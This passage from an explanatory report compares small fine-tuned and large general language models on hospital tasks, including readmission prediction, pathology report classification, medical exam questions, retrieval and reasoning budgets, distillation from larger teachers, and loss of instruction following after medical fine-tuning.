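Comparing a fine-tuned small model with a zero-shot large one makes sense for a hospital that has plenty of labelled data and can only rent a large model as it comes. A hospital might also put worked examples in the large model's prompt, or fine-tune a large open-weight model itself. These options are the most likely to narrow the gap between the small and large models, and a table that compares only the two extremes omits them.

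The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model offers the closest to a fair comparison, but it was only lightly fine-tuned. To fit it on one machine with eight graphics cards, Jiang and colleagues used LoRA at a low setting (rank 8) on only two parts of each layer. On a Llama model of this size, those settings leave about 16 million trainable parameters, or 0.02% of the total, whereas fine-tuning adjusted all of Lang1-1B's parameters. Even so, the larger model came within 5 points without any clinical pre-training. More thorough fine-tuning might have closed the gap, but they did not test this.

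GPT-4o was at a different disadvantage because the team could not see the probabilities behind its answers. Instead, they asked each question 10 times and counted the replies, usually for only 1,000 patients per task. Ten replies per patient give only a coarse ranking. Suppose the model would answer "yes" 3% of the time for one patient and 8% for another. In about a third of such pairs, neither patient would get a "yes" in 10 tries, and they would count as tied in the AUROC. GPT-4o's 59.5% therefore probably understates its ability.

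For consistency with NYUTron, the team also cut every note to its first 512 tokens. The readmission notes average about 1,000 words, so the models received less than half of a typical note. Zero-shot models did no better when the team gave them longer inputs, which suggests that the cut didn't cause their poor scores. The team didn't repeat this check with the fine-tuned models, and a large one might gain more from the full text.

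### Cancer reports in British Columbia

Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, made a similar comparison at British Columbia's cancer registry. They fine-tuned encoders of 108 to 345 million parameters on pathology reports and compared them with Mistral NeMo, a general model with 12 billion parameters, used zero-shot. The three tasks were to identify reports of tumours that the registry must record, assign each tumour to one of 19 groups, and identify which of six types of leukaemia a patient had. The scores are macro F1.

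| Model | Must it be recorded? (40,000 training reports) | Tumour group (16,000) | Leukaemia type (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, general encoder | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| PathologyBERT, pathology encoder | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GatorTron, clinical encoder | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GatorTron with extra training on registry reports | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

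According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuned encoders consistently beat Mistral, but the paper's results include two exceptions. RoBERTa and PathologyBERT, fine-tuned on only 1,000 reports, did worse than Mistral at identifying leukaemia types. GatorTron did best on this task, and further pre-training on a million of the registry's unlabelled reports raised its score from 0.78 to 0.89. This extra pre-training did not improve its scores on the two tasks with more labels. A hospital with few labelled reports may therefore gain more from pre-training on its unlabelled reports than a hospital with many labelled ones.

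*Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how many labelled reports a registry needs. A few thousand are enough for a yes-or-no question if the two answers are about equally common, but sorting tumours into more than ten types, some of them rare, takes tens of thousands.

### What simpler models achieve

Hospitals have long predicted outcomes without language models. A common method, gradient-boosted trees, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees work on structured data, such as diagnosis codes, test results and drug orders, and usually run on an ordinary computer.

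NYUTron beat gradient-boosted trees by 5.4 points on readmission, but those trees were given only four facts about each patient: length of stay, whether the admission was an emergency, burden of chronic illness and recent emergency visits. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gave the method a fairer test, using records from the Boston hospital to train trees on counts of how often each medical code appeared for a patient.

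| Model | Death in hospital | Stay over 7 days | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| EHR-BERT, fine-tuned encoder | 96.1% | 87.0% | 78.2% |
| GLoC-EHR, fine-tuned language model | 95.6% | 87.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 82.7% | 63.9% | 52.7% |

The trees beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 25 AUROC points on readmission and came within about 3 points of the best model, which Shin and Kim built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Asking Llama to reason step by step lowered all three of its scores. These AUROCs can't be compared with Lang1's because the hospitals and inputs differ. The Lang1 paper relies on NYUTron's earlier comparison for its evidence against structured models. A hospital with good coded records should try trees first, since a small language model may add too little to justify the extra work.

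### Do newer general models change the result?

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are old models by late-2026 standards. The strongest evidence that newer ones have caught up is in *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 large language models with fine-tuned encoders and conventional methods. Without training on the task, OpenAI's o3-mini-high predicted readmission from discharge notes with an AUROC of 87.6%, and GPT-5 reached 86.3%. Both easily beat the best fine-tuned encoder, GatorTron. On predicting death from notes written in the first 24 hours, a later version of DeepSeek R1 scored 90.8%, GPT-5 89.8% and GatorTron 88.0%.

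These results weaken the claim that general models cannot predict readmission, but they rest on only 200 test patients per task. In the task of predicting death from early notes, only 20 patients died. With so few deaths, an AUROC near 90% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, using a standard approximation, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. The readmission result is also weakened because Zhu and colleagues counted patients who died within 30 days of discharge as readmitted. A model can therefore score better by recognising dying patients, which general models already do well. Five clinicians also rated the accuracy and safety of the leading model's explanations at only 2.8 out of 5 for readmission, compared with 4.3 for deaths.

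Fully trained models kept a clear lead on structured data. AdaCare, a specialised network, scored 94.3% at identifying patients who died in hospital, while GPT-5 scored 81.3%. GPT-4o did better than conventional models when labels were scarce. Given a carefully written prompt that included examples, it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model, with only 10 examples to train on, scored 80.0%.

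Other studies mostly agree about structured prediction. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, favoured locally trained models. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that frontier models gave realistic survival estimates without training but generally trailed purpose-built methods. It suggests that general models are most useful where a hospital has too little data to train its own.

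Whether a small model beats a frontier model can also depend on which frontier model it is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?*, a 2026 study of social media posts rather than hospital records, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, just ahead of GPT-5.6-luna at 0.806 but behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. A hospital that gets poor results from one large model might still get better results from another.

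### What the winning tasks have in common

Small models trained on hospital records do best when the possible answers are fixed, the hospital has many labelled examples, and public text contains little of the information needed to choose between the answers. The third condition is the hardest to check, but Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, varied the outcome while keeping the model and hospital the same. They compared zero-shot predictions from the model, which has 9 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, with those from gradient-boosted trees trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients.

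For death in hospital, the language model scored 92.6% and the trees 90.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their scores for readmission were also close, at 67.1% and 68.4%. But the trees were better at predicting, two hours after a patient reached the emergency department, whether the hospital would admit them, scoring 82.4% to the language model's 74.2%. They needed only about 100 labelled patients to match the language model on that task. Severe illness looks much the same everywhere, while the decision to admit someone also depends on local practice. Lee and colleagues had adapted their model on notes from the same hospital, which may have helped it, but the general model they started from showed the same pattern.

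Even when a general model ranks patients well, a hospital needs outcomes from some of its own patients to turn the model's scores into usable risks. Lee and colleagues' model predicted an average risk of death of 31%, when only 2.6% of the patients died. Adjusting its scores using 50 patients whose outcomes were known cut the average error in its probabilities from 29 percentage points to about 3, without changing the ranking. *ReMedi* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemini-2.5-Flash predicted death for 99.6% of the patients who died and 99.2% of those who survived. Putting similar patients in the prompt may not solve this. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a study of 90-day survival among cancer patients, found that doing so made models predict death less often but did not improve their predictions.

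Of the three tasks introduced at the start, readmission suits a small trained model best. The answer is yes or no, and the hospital's records provide a label for every patient within 30 days, without any work from experts. Tumour staging also has fixed answers, but experts have to label the reports, and the stage is often written in the report, where a good general model can find it. A small model's lead on this task is more likely to disappear as general models improve. The doctor's drug question meets none of the three conditions, since much of the knowledge it requires is in published text.

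## How much accuracy does size add, and what can replace it?

A large model should have its clearest advantage on the doctor's question about the patient with failing kidneys, because the answer depends on medical knowledge that isn't in the hospital's own records. Measuring that advantage requires comparing models that differ as little as possible except in size. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on the same 3,076 multiple-choice questions.

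The questions came from four public sets. MedQA (1,273 questions), from the US medical licensing exam, describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step. MedBullets (303) has similar cases written for exam practice. MedMCQA (1,000), from Indian entrance exams, mostly tests single facts. PubMedQA (500) gives a study's abstract and asks whether the answer to its research question is yes, no or maybe.

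The larger model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The table shows its lead in each pair. The last two columns leave out PubMedQA, and the final column comes from a second test in which the models had to write their own answers.

| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model | All 3,076 questions | 2,576 questions, with choices | Same 2,576, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5.6 Luna (size undisclosed) | 10.9 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
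| DeepSeek | V4 Flash (284 billion) | V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.7 Plus (size undisclosed) | 5.5 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 18.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | 10.4 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Google | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Mean | | | 8.7 | 10.1 | 13.4 |

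That average combines different kinds of comparison. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is smaller than the 1.6-trillion-parameter model it is paired with, but its own 284 billion parameters would take up 142 GB even at 4 bits each. MedGemma 27B is the larger model of its pair, but a hospital could run it on one graphics card. In each of the other four pairs, a hospital could run the smaller model itself but would probably have to rent the larger one. The larger model led by an average of 11.4 points in those four pairs.

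Some of that lead may be because the larger models are newer. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B nine months before Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS 20B eleven months before GPT-5.6 Luna. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested GPT-OSS 120B, which came out in the same month as the 20B version. It led the 20B version by 6.1 points, compared with Luna's lead of 10.9.

The larger models' lead also depended on whether the question came with a source to read. They led by 13.4 points on MedBullets, where a model has to rely on what it has learned, but by only 1.3 on PubMedQA, where it can read the study's abstract.

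Accuracy depended more on the choice of smaller model than on moving up to a larger one. On MedQA, the smaller models scored from 67.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 94.0% (V4 Flash), while the six larger models were within 5.9 points of one another. The range is wide even without V4 Flash, since Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, 24.4 points above the similarly sized Llama and only 2.8 points below the larger Qwen 3.7 Plus.

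Size used to be a better guide to accuracy. Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, tested 37 models available by August 2024 on almost 11,000 unpublished questions from Italian medical exams. Models with 5 to 10 billion parameters averaged 47%, and those with 50 to 100 billion averaged 87%. Small models have improved a lot since then. Qwen 3.5 9B scores well above GPT-4's 2023 result of 86.1% on MedQA.

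Memorised exam questions are unlikely to explain why larger models score higher, even though the questions are widely available online. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to write the question they belonged to. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. But in each pair of models, the larger one reconstructed the questions that only it had answered correctly less often than usual, by 6.5 points on average.

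### Taking the answer choices away

A model that cannot produce the right answer may still pick it from a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore asked the MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets questions again without the answer choices. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each written answer with the official one. A veterinarian they hired checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The larger model's lead on these questions grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, widening in all six pairs. In the four pairs that matter most to a hospital, the lead averaged 17.4 points.

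The 31-point fall makes the models look less knowledgeable than they are. Some of the questions hardly make sense without the choices, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. The models also wrote much less without the choices, using about 690 tokens per question, including the question itself, compared with about 2,180 with them. Qwen 3.5 9B went from about 5,700 tokens to 530, so shorter reasoning may explain much of its large drop in accuracy. But shorter reasoning can't fully explain the wider gap between larger and smaller models, because both Mistral models cut their output by about the same proportion and the larger one's lead still grew.

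Removing the answer choices also changed which small model scored highest. With the choices, MedGemma 27B scored 86.1%, Qwen 3.5 9B 83.3% and GPT-OSS 20B 77.4%. Without them, GPT-OSS 20B led with 49.9%, followed by MedGemma 27B at 48.5% and Qwen 3.5 9B at 46.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 65.9%. A hospital that picked its small model by exam score could pick the wrong one for doctors' open questions.

### An equation for accuracy

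*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) measured how far other methods can make up for a lack of size. It tested Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, and MedGemma 4B and 27B, the medical versions of the two larger ones. All five count as small here, so the results are about replacing a 27-billion-parameter model rather than a frontier one.

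They describe a model's accuracy as a sum:

A = A_base(S) + Δ_F(S, F, P) + Δ_P(S, F, P, b, C) + Δ_C(C) − Ω(P, b, C)

A is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. A_base is what a general model with S billion parameters scores when it answers directly. Δ_F is the gain from medical fine-tuning, where F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a general one. Δ_P is the gain or loss from the prompting method P, which may include a reasoning budget of b tokens. Δ_C is the gain from having the relevant document in the prompt, where C is 1 if the document is there and 0 if it isn't. Ω is a penalty for reasoning too long about a document that already contains the answer.

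For the general Gemma models, the first term is roughly

A_base(S) = 34.9 + 14.4 × log10(S)

so ten times as many parameters add 14.4 points. The paper prints 21.6 in place of 34.9, but that would put the 1-billion-parameter model at 21.6%, when it actually scored 34.6%. Refitting the line to the three measured scores gives 34.9. On this line, a model with 4 billion parameters starts about 12 points behind one with 27 billion, and the substitutes have to make up that difference.

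The gain from fine-tuning, for the 27-billion-parameter model, is

Δ_F = F × (4.6 + 9.5 × V)

where V is 1 if the model votes over several answers or reasons at length, and 0 otherwise. Long reasoning without a document adds

Δ_P = D × (1 − e^(−b/τ))

where D is the most that extra reasoning can add and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. For MedGemma 27B, D is 22.0 points and τ is 350 tokens.

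For MedGemma 27B with 1,024 tokens of reasoning and no document, the terms add up to 55.5 + 14.1 + 20.8 = 90.4%, but the model scored 80.1%. The sum is too high because it counts one gain twice. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula fitted D to MedGemma's own scores, which already include the extra benefit that fine-tuning brings to long reasoning, and Δ_F adds that benefit again. Counting it only once removes 9.5 points and gives 80.9%, close to the actual score.

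The paper describes the equation as a fit to its own data and warns that other models would need new constants. It bases its recommended configurations on a table of measured scores instead. The equation is still useful for showing that the value of one method depends on which others a hospital uses with it.

### Longer reasoning, voting and fine-tuning

MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 medical and biomedical questions, shows the effect of each method most clearly. The models answered the questions without any documents, and their scores are percentages.

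| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Vote over five answers | At least 1,024 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 46.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 80.1 |

Asking a model to reason step by step, as is commonly advised, made the smallest models less accurate. Gemma-3 1B lost 6.9 points and Gemma-3 4B lost 3.9, while Gemma-3 27B gained 3.1. On PubMedQA questions without the abstract, Gemma-3 1B fell from 40.2% to 18.0%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula think that small models switch from correct answers to wrong ones as they reason. They estimate that this prompt starts to help at about 8 billion parameters, but they tested no models between 4 and 27 billion.

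Software lengthened each model's reasoning by returning it to the model with a prompt to reconsider, repeating this until the total length reached a set minimum. This raised every model's score on MIRAGE, even the smallest model's. But no 4-billion-parameter model, with any method tested, reached the 55.3% that Gemma-3 27B scored by answering directly.

In voting, the model answered each question five times and software took the most common answer. MedGemma 27B gained 15.2 points over a single step-by-step answer, because its mistakes varied while its correct answers tended to agree. Gemma-3 1B gained nothing. Disagreement among the five answers can also give a hospital a rough warning of errors. All five agreed for 15.3% of the questions that a model got right, but for only 0.7% of those it got wrong. Software could send cases where the answers differ to a doctor, though there would be many.

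Voting between different models adds less accuracy. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had their six smaller models vote, the group scored 85.1%, below the 86.8% that the best model scored alone. The weaker models outvoted the stronger ones too often.

Fine-tuning appeared to help much more when combined with voting. MedGemma 27B was 4.6 points ahead of Gemma-3 27B when both answered directly, and 15.7 points ahead when both used voting. A quick test using only direct answers would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

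Fine-tuning helped less on less familiar questions. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also used 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams, which are less likely to be in the models' training data than widely copied American ones. On these, the two 27-billion-parameter models both scored 48.1% when answering directly, and fine-tuning added only 5.2 points with voting. At 4 billion parameters, the general model's best score was 52.5% and the medical model's was 43.2%. No model reached the 65% pass mark with any method. MedGemma 27B scored highest, at 60.3% with long reasoning, while the median physician scores between 70% and 80%, depending on the specialty.

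### Giving the model the right document

Retrieval made up for smaller model size more than any other method did. Adding the relevant abstract to the prompt raised the five models' direct scores on PubMedQA by 18 to 40 points. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula use "equivalence points" for combinations in which a cheaper or smaller model comes close to or beats a reference model.

| Reference model | Score | Substitute | Score | Abstract supplied |
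|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, step by step | 77.4% | Gemma-3 4B, 128 tokens | 76.0% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B, step by step | 77.4% | MedGemma 4B, 256 tokens | 76.5% | Yes |
| Gemma-3 27B, direct answer | 60.0% | Gemma-3 1B, 128 tokens | 67.3% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B, direct answer | 59.9% | Gemma-3 27B, 256 tokens | 63.8% | No |

The first row is the most useful to a hospital. A general model with 4 billion parameters matched a medical model nearly seven times its size, within the margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison in the third row favours the smaller model, because Gemma-3 27B reached 72.2% when it was also given time to reason.

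These are best-case results, because every prompt contained the abstract that answered the question, which no real search can guarantee. Some very poor scores without the abstract also inflate the gain from adding it. Gemma-3 27B got only 21.2% right unaided, worse than guessing among three answers. All the questions were multiple choice, so the experiment does not show how well a small model with a search tool would answer the doctor's drug question in its own words.

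Long reasoning, which helped when the models had no document, did damage when they had one. MedGemma 27B fell from 77.4% to 70.1% when it had to produce at least 1,024 tokens, and the other four models lost between 8.3 and 12.7 points from their best scores. The equation describes this loss as

Ω = C × w × max(0, b − b*)

where b* is the best budget and w is the loss per token beyond it. For MedGemma 4B, b* is 256 tokens and w is 1.6 points per 100 tokens, so a budget of 1,024 should cost it 768 × 1.6/100 = 12.3 points. The measured loss was 12.7.

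Given the abstract, MedGemma 4B abandoned 13.2% of its initially correct answers when the software made it keep reasoning. The prompt may be partly responsible because it told the model to consider alternatives and look for diagnoses it had missed, but the same prompt improved scores when there was no abstract. Voting avoided most of the damage because the model generated each of the five answers from scratch. When a doctor asks about a drug and the search finds the right guideline, a short answer based on that guideline is probably safer than a long deliberation.

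### Fine-tuning models that run on local hardware

Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, tested fine-tuning on a task closer to clinical work. The model read the patient's history and a written description of the scans, then chose a diagnosis from a list. They trained it on 1,895 cases from Eurorad, a European library of radiology cases, and tested it on 207 newer cases that the library published in 2025.

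| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.5% | not fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.4% | not fine-tuned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.8% | not fine-tuned |

Qwen3.5-35B is slightly above the limit for "small" used here, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes about 20 GB, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. After fine-tuning, it was 1.5 points behind GPT-5.1, a difference of three cases out of 207. With a test this small, Qwen's true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 83% to 92%, so the result cannot show whether the two models are equally good. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

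The gain for GPT-OSS 20B cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because Munim and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned version a more elaborate procedure for generating answers. A newer general model can also make fine-tuning unnecessary. Gemma 4 31B equalled the fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B without any fine-tuning.

A separate model classified 87% of the wrong answers across all models tested as plausible alternatives from the list. Answers unrelated to the case came only from the smaller versions of Qwen, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, where they made up 14% and 17% of the errors. A doctor would probably spot an unrelated answer more easily than a plausible wrong one.

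### Learning from a larger teacher

The Eurorad cases included the correct diagnosis and a radiologist's discussion, but not the kind of step-by-step reasoning that these models learn from, so Munim and colleagues had larger models write it. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the training text for GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen3.5-122B did the same for Qwen3.5-35B. The small models therefore improved partly because of models that a hospital with modest hardware could not run.

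MedPsy, a pair of medical models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, takes this much further. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues at Tether AI Research (*MedPsy*, 2026) built them from small Qwen3 models and about 10 million synthetic training examples. In the first two of four training stages, the models imitated answers from Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, first on a broad range of questions and then on a smaller set of clinical ones. In the last two, they practised exam questions with known answers and were rewarded for getting them right, with the questions they kept failing saved for the end.

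MedPsy-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop or a phone, averaged 70.5% on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. That is about level with the 70.0% scored by MedGemma-27B, which is nearly seven times its size. The original Qwen3 model scored 63.1%.

How a model compares with others can depend on who tests it. Vitabile and colleagues measured MedGemma-27B at 83.3% on MedQA, while Nananukul and Kejriwal measured it at 92.0%. That 8.7-point difference is as big as the average lead of a larger model over a smaller one. MedPsy's half-point lead over MedGemma-27B therefore means very little, but it is credible that MedPsy, a much smaller model, performs at a similar level.

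MedPsy's developers trained it on the output of a larger model, Baichuan-M3-235B, so they write that "the teacher's ceiling directly bounds the student's". The teacher averaged 74.8% on the same seven sets, and MedPsy-4B scored about 4 points lower with a fifty-ninth of the parameters.

Imitating its teacher accounted for 6.2 of the 7.4 points that MedPsy-4B gained on multiple-choice questions. Practice on questions with known answers added the other 1.2. The reward in this kind of practice does not depend on the teacher, so in principle it could take a student past its teacher.

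For open-ended answers, MedPsy-4B's improvement came entirely from imitation. HealthBench tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, using criteria that 262 physicians wrote for what each reply should include or avoid. MedPsy-4B's score rose from 63 to 74 in the first stage of imitation and then stayed there. A correct diagnosis is easy to reward automatically, but there is no answer key for a good explanation to a worried patient, so the small model had to learn by copying good explanations.

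MedPsy-4B beat MedGemma-27B on HealthBench by 74 to 65. The scores depend heavily on which model does the grading. On the hardest conversations, one grader gave MedPsy-4B 58 points and a stricter one gave it 29. But all three graders ranked the models in the same order, so MedPsy-4B's lead over MedGemma-27B looks real.

Once trained, a student model runs without its teacher, so a hospital could keep using MedPsy if Baichuan's model became unavailable. But developing better small models this way requires someone to keep building large ones and to let others train on their output. Anyone who argues that small models make large ones unnecessary therefore has to explain where the next generation's training examples will come from.

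### How much size a task can use

A model needs much less stored knowledge when the answer is already in the patient's record. Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer patients in Finland, and the models had to write their answers rather than pick from a list. Qwen3-30B scored 95.1%, almost the same as the 95.3% of Llama-3.1-70B, and even Qwen3-4B reached 91.1%. Small models can evidently write good answers from a record, but they struggle when they have to recall the answer from training.

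Here too, the choice among small models mattered more than size. Gemma-3-4B scored 72.6%, 18.5 points below Qwen3-4B. The models differed even more on some questions, such as whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, where accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. A hospital should look at the results for each question it cares about, because a model with a good average can still get one of them wrong almost every time.

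Size did not eliminate serious errors either. Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate model, made clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers. Sometimes rewording a question was enough to turn a correct answer into a clinically significant error.

The best model size can differ between prediction tasks that use the same data. In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) trained encoders of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, on diagnosis and medication codes from 32 Japanese hospitals. They fine-tuned each one to predict whether a patient would develop high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease within a year, or start taking amlodipine (for blood pressure) or pregabalin (for nerve pain).

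Disease predictions kept improving with model size up to the larger models, which had 32 to 101 million parameters. Medication predictions stopped improving at 11 million, even though the larger models were still better at the pre-training task of filling in hidden codes. Aratake and colleagues suggest this is because a new prescription follows mostly from recent events and treatment guidelines, while a disease develops slowly and leaves only scattered signs in the record.

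The best encoder also beat gradient-boosted trees in each task, so pre-training was worthwhile, but increasing the model's size was worthwhile only for some predictions. For the readmission task, a hospital could start with a small encoder and train larger ones until the extra size no longer improves predictions for its own patients.

### Rare cases

Rare diseases offer few examples for fine-tuning. Of the 207 cases in the Eurorad test, 23 were too hard for most of the models, including unusual types of tumour, uncommon infections and rare inherited syndromes. Two of the rare cases, both involving bones or soft tissue, were solved only by the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B. Its training set contained a case of the same rare bone tumour as one of them and several infections related to the other. Munim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helped mainly by exposing the model to similar cases, not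 by making it a better reasoner.

The other substitutes also have limits here. Voting helps only if the model finds the right diagnosis more often than any wrong one. Long reasoning can draw out knowledge the model already has, but it can't provide knowledge of a disease the model never learned about. Still, on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, MedPsy-4B got 31% right after all four stages of training, while MedGemma-27B, with nearly seven times the parameters, got 25%.

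Retrieval is the most promising remedy because a published case report could supply knowledge missing from the model, but a person or the system must suspect the right disease before searching for it. No family of models, large or small, stood out on the 23 hard Eurorad cases, so a hospital that rents the largest model available will still need a specialist for patients like these.

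## Does medical training help a model answer questions and follow instructions?

A medical model usually has the same number of parameters as the general model it was built from, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the medical training. That training has usually done little to raise scores on exam questions, and has often lowered them by a few points.

The table covers five such comparisons and shows how many percentage points each medical version gained or lost on three public question sets. The first three rows come from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) and the last two from *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

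| Medical version | General version | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.0 | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | −6.5 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | −3.8 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-MedQA | Llama-3-8B | −8.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 |

Only Meditron3-8B improved on all three sets. The other four scored lower on both sets of exam questions, though a change of two or three points on MedQA's 1,273 questions could be due to chance. The comparison in the last row is less exact, because the developer of Llama-3-8B-MedQA seems to have started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. These results are consistent with what Dada and colleagues found for nearly all the medical models they tested.

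Wang and colleagues tested nine general and eight medical models of up to about 9 billion parameters, looking for one that a Canadian emergency department could run on a single graphics card. The best general model beat the best medical one on all four tasks, by 6.7 points on both MedMCQA and MedQA, 2.4 on PubMedQA and 1.7 on a set of medical abstracts.

This is weaker evidence against medical training than it seems, because the two groups were not alike. The medical group included a Chinese-language BERT for picking out medical terms and three tools for summarising or simplifying text. None of these was built to answer exam questions, and they scored about as well as guessing. In the general group, Gemma-2-9B scored 28% on MedQA while Llama-3-8B scored 60%, probably because of a fault in the test setup.

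On the abstracts, the original Llama-3-8B scored 24.3%. One medical version did slightly better, at 24.6%, and the other clearly better, at 32.0%. Wang and colleagues call this a summarising task, but they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. No model would reproduce nearly a third of the reference summaries word for word, so the expected answers were probably short labels. None of the four tasks used an emergency department's own notes.

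### How fine-tuning can weaken instruction following

Medical training may also make a model worse at following instructions, which exam scores don't measure. Before releasing a general model, developers usually train it on many examples of requests and suitable replies, so that it does what a prompt asks, such as answering in one word or filling in a form. If another developer then trains it only on medical text, that training changes the same parameters without rewarding the model for following instructions. The model can then lose some of this ability, which researchers call forgetting.

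Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the medical loss. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each parameter increases. For a small step, the effect on the model's loss on ordinary instructions is roughly

change = −η × (g_med · g_inst)

where η is the size of the step, g_med and g_inst are the gradients of the medical and instruction losses, and the dot means multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding the results. Take a model with two parameters, with g_med = (1, 2), g_inst = (1, −1) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so the instruction loss rises by 0.1. The medical loss meanwhile falls by about 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5, and a developer who watches only that number sees an improvement. Mixing ordinary instructions into the medical examples reduces the damage, because the training then pushes back whenever the instruction loss rises.

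The format of the medical examples can also make a model worse at following instructions. If most of them pose an exam question and answer it with a paragraph of reasoning followed by a letter, the model may learn to reply that way to everything. Suppose the cancer registry's software prompts the model for the N stage alone and accepts only codes such as "N0". A model trained on these examples might reply that the pathologist found no cancer in twelve lymph nodes, so the stage is N0. The software would reject this answer even though a doctor would be happy with it.

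In *Leveraging electronic health records for atrial fibrillation cohort generation*, Domingo-Aldama, Merino Prado and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Spanish discharge reports. They wanted to know whether atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had returned or persisted between one month and two years after a patient's first episode. The models had to reply with only a label for yes, no or unknown. An answer with anything added counted as wrong, even if it contained the right label.

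The table shows each model's accuracy on 108 test patients, with the number of badly formatted answers in brackets. MedGemma-27B is the medical version of Gemma-3-27B, and Aloe-Beta-8B is a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| How the model received the reports | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Aloe-Beta-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 41% (0) | 28% (38) | 49% (0) | 40% (0) |
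| As a running summary | 69% (0) | 63% (0) | 59% (0) | 49% (0) |
| One by one, with the date of the first episode | 74% (0) | 70% (5) | 48% (7) | 62% (8) |
| One by one, sorted into time periods | not tested | not tested | 61% (3) | 66% (8) |

MedGemma often added unrequested explanations. When it received the reports one by one, these caused format errors in five answers. If all five contained the right label, its accuracy without those errors would have been about 75%, the same as Gemma's. With the running summary, MedGemma made no format errors but still trailed Gemma by 6 percentage points, or about six patients. That gap could be due to chance, so unrequested explanations may account for most of MedGemma's deficit.

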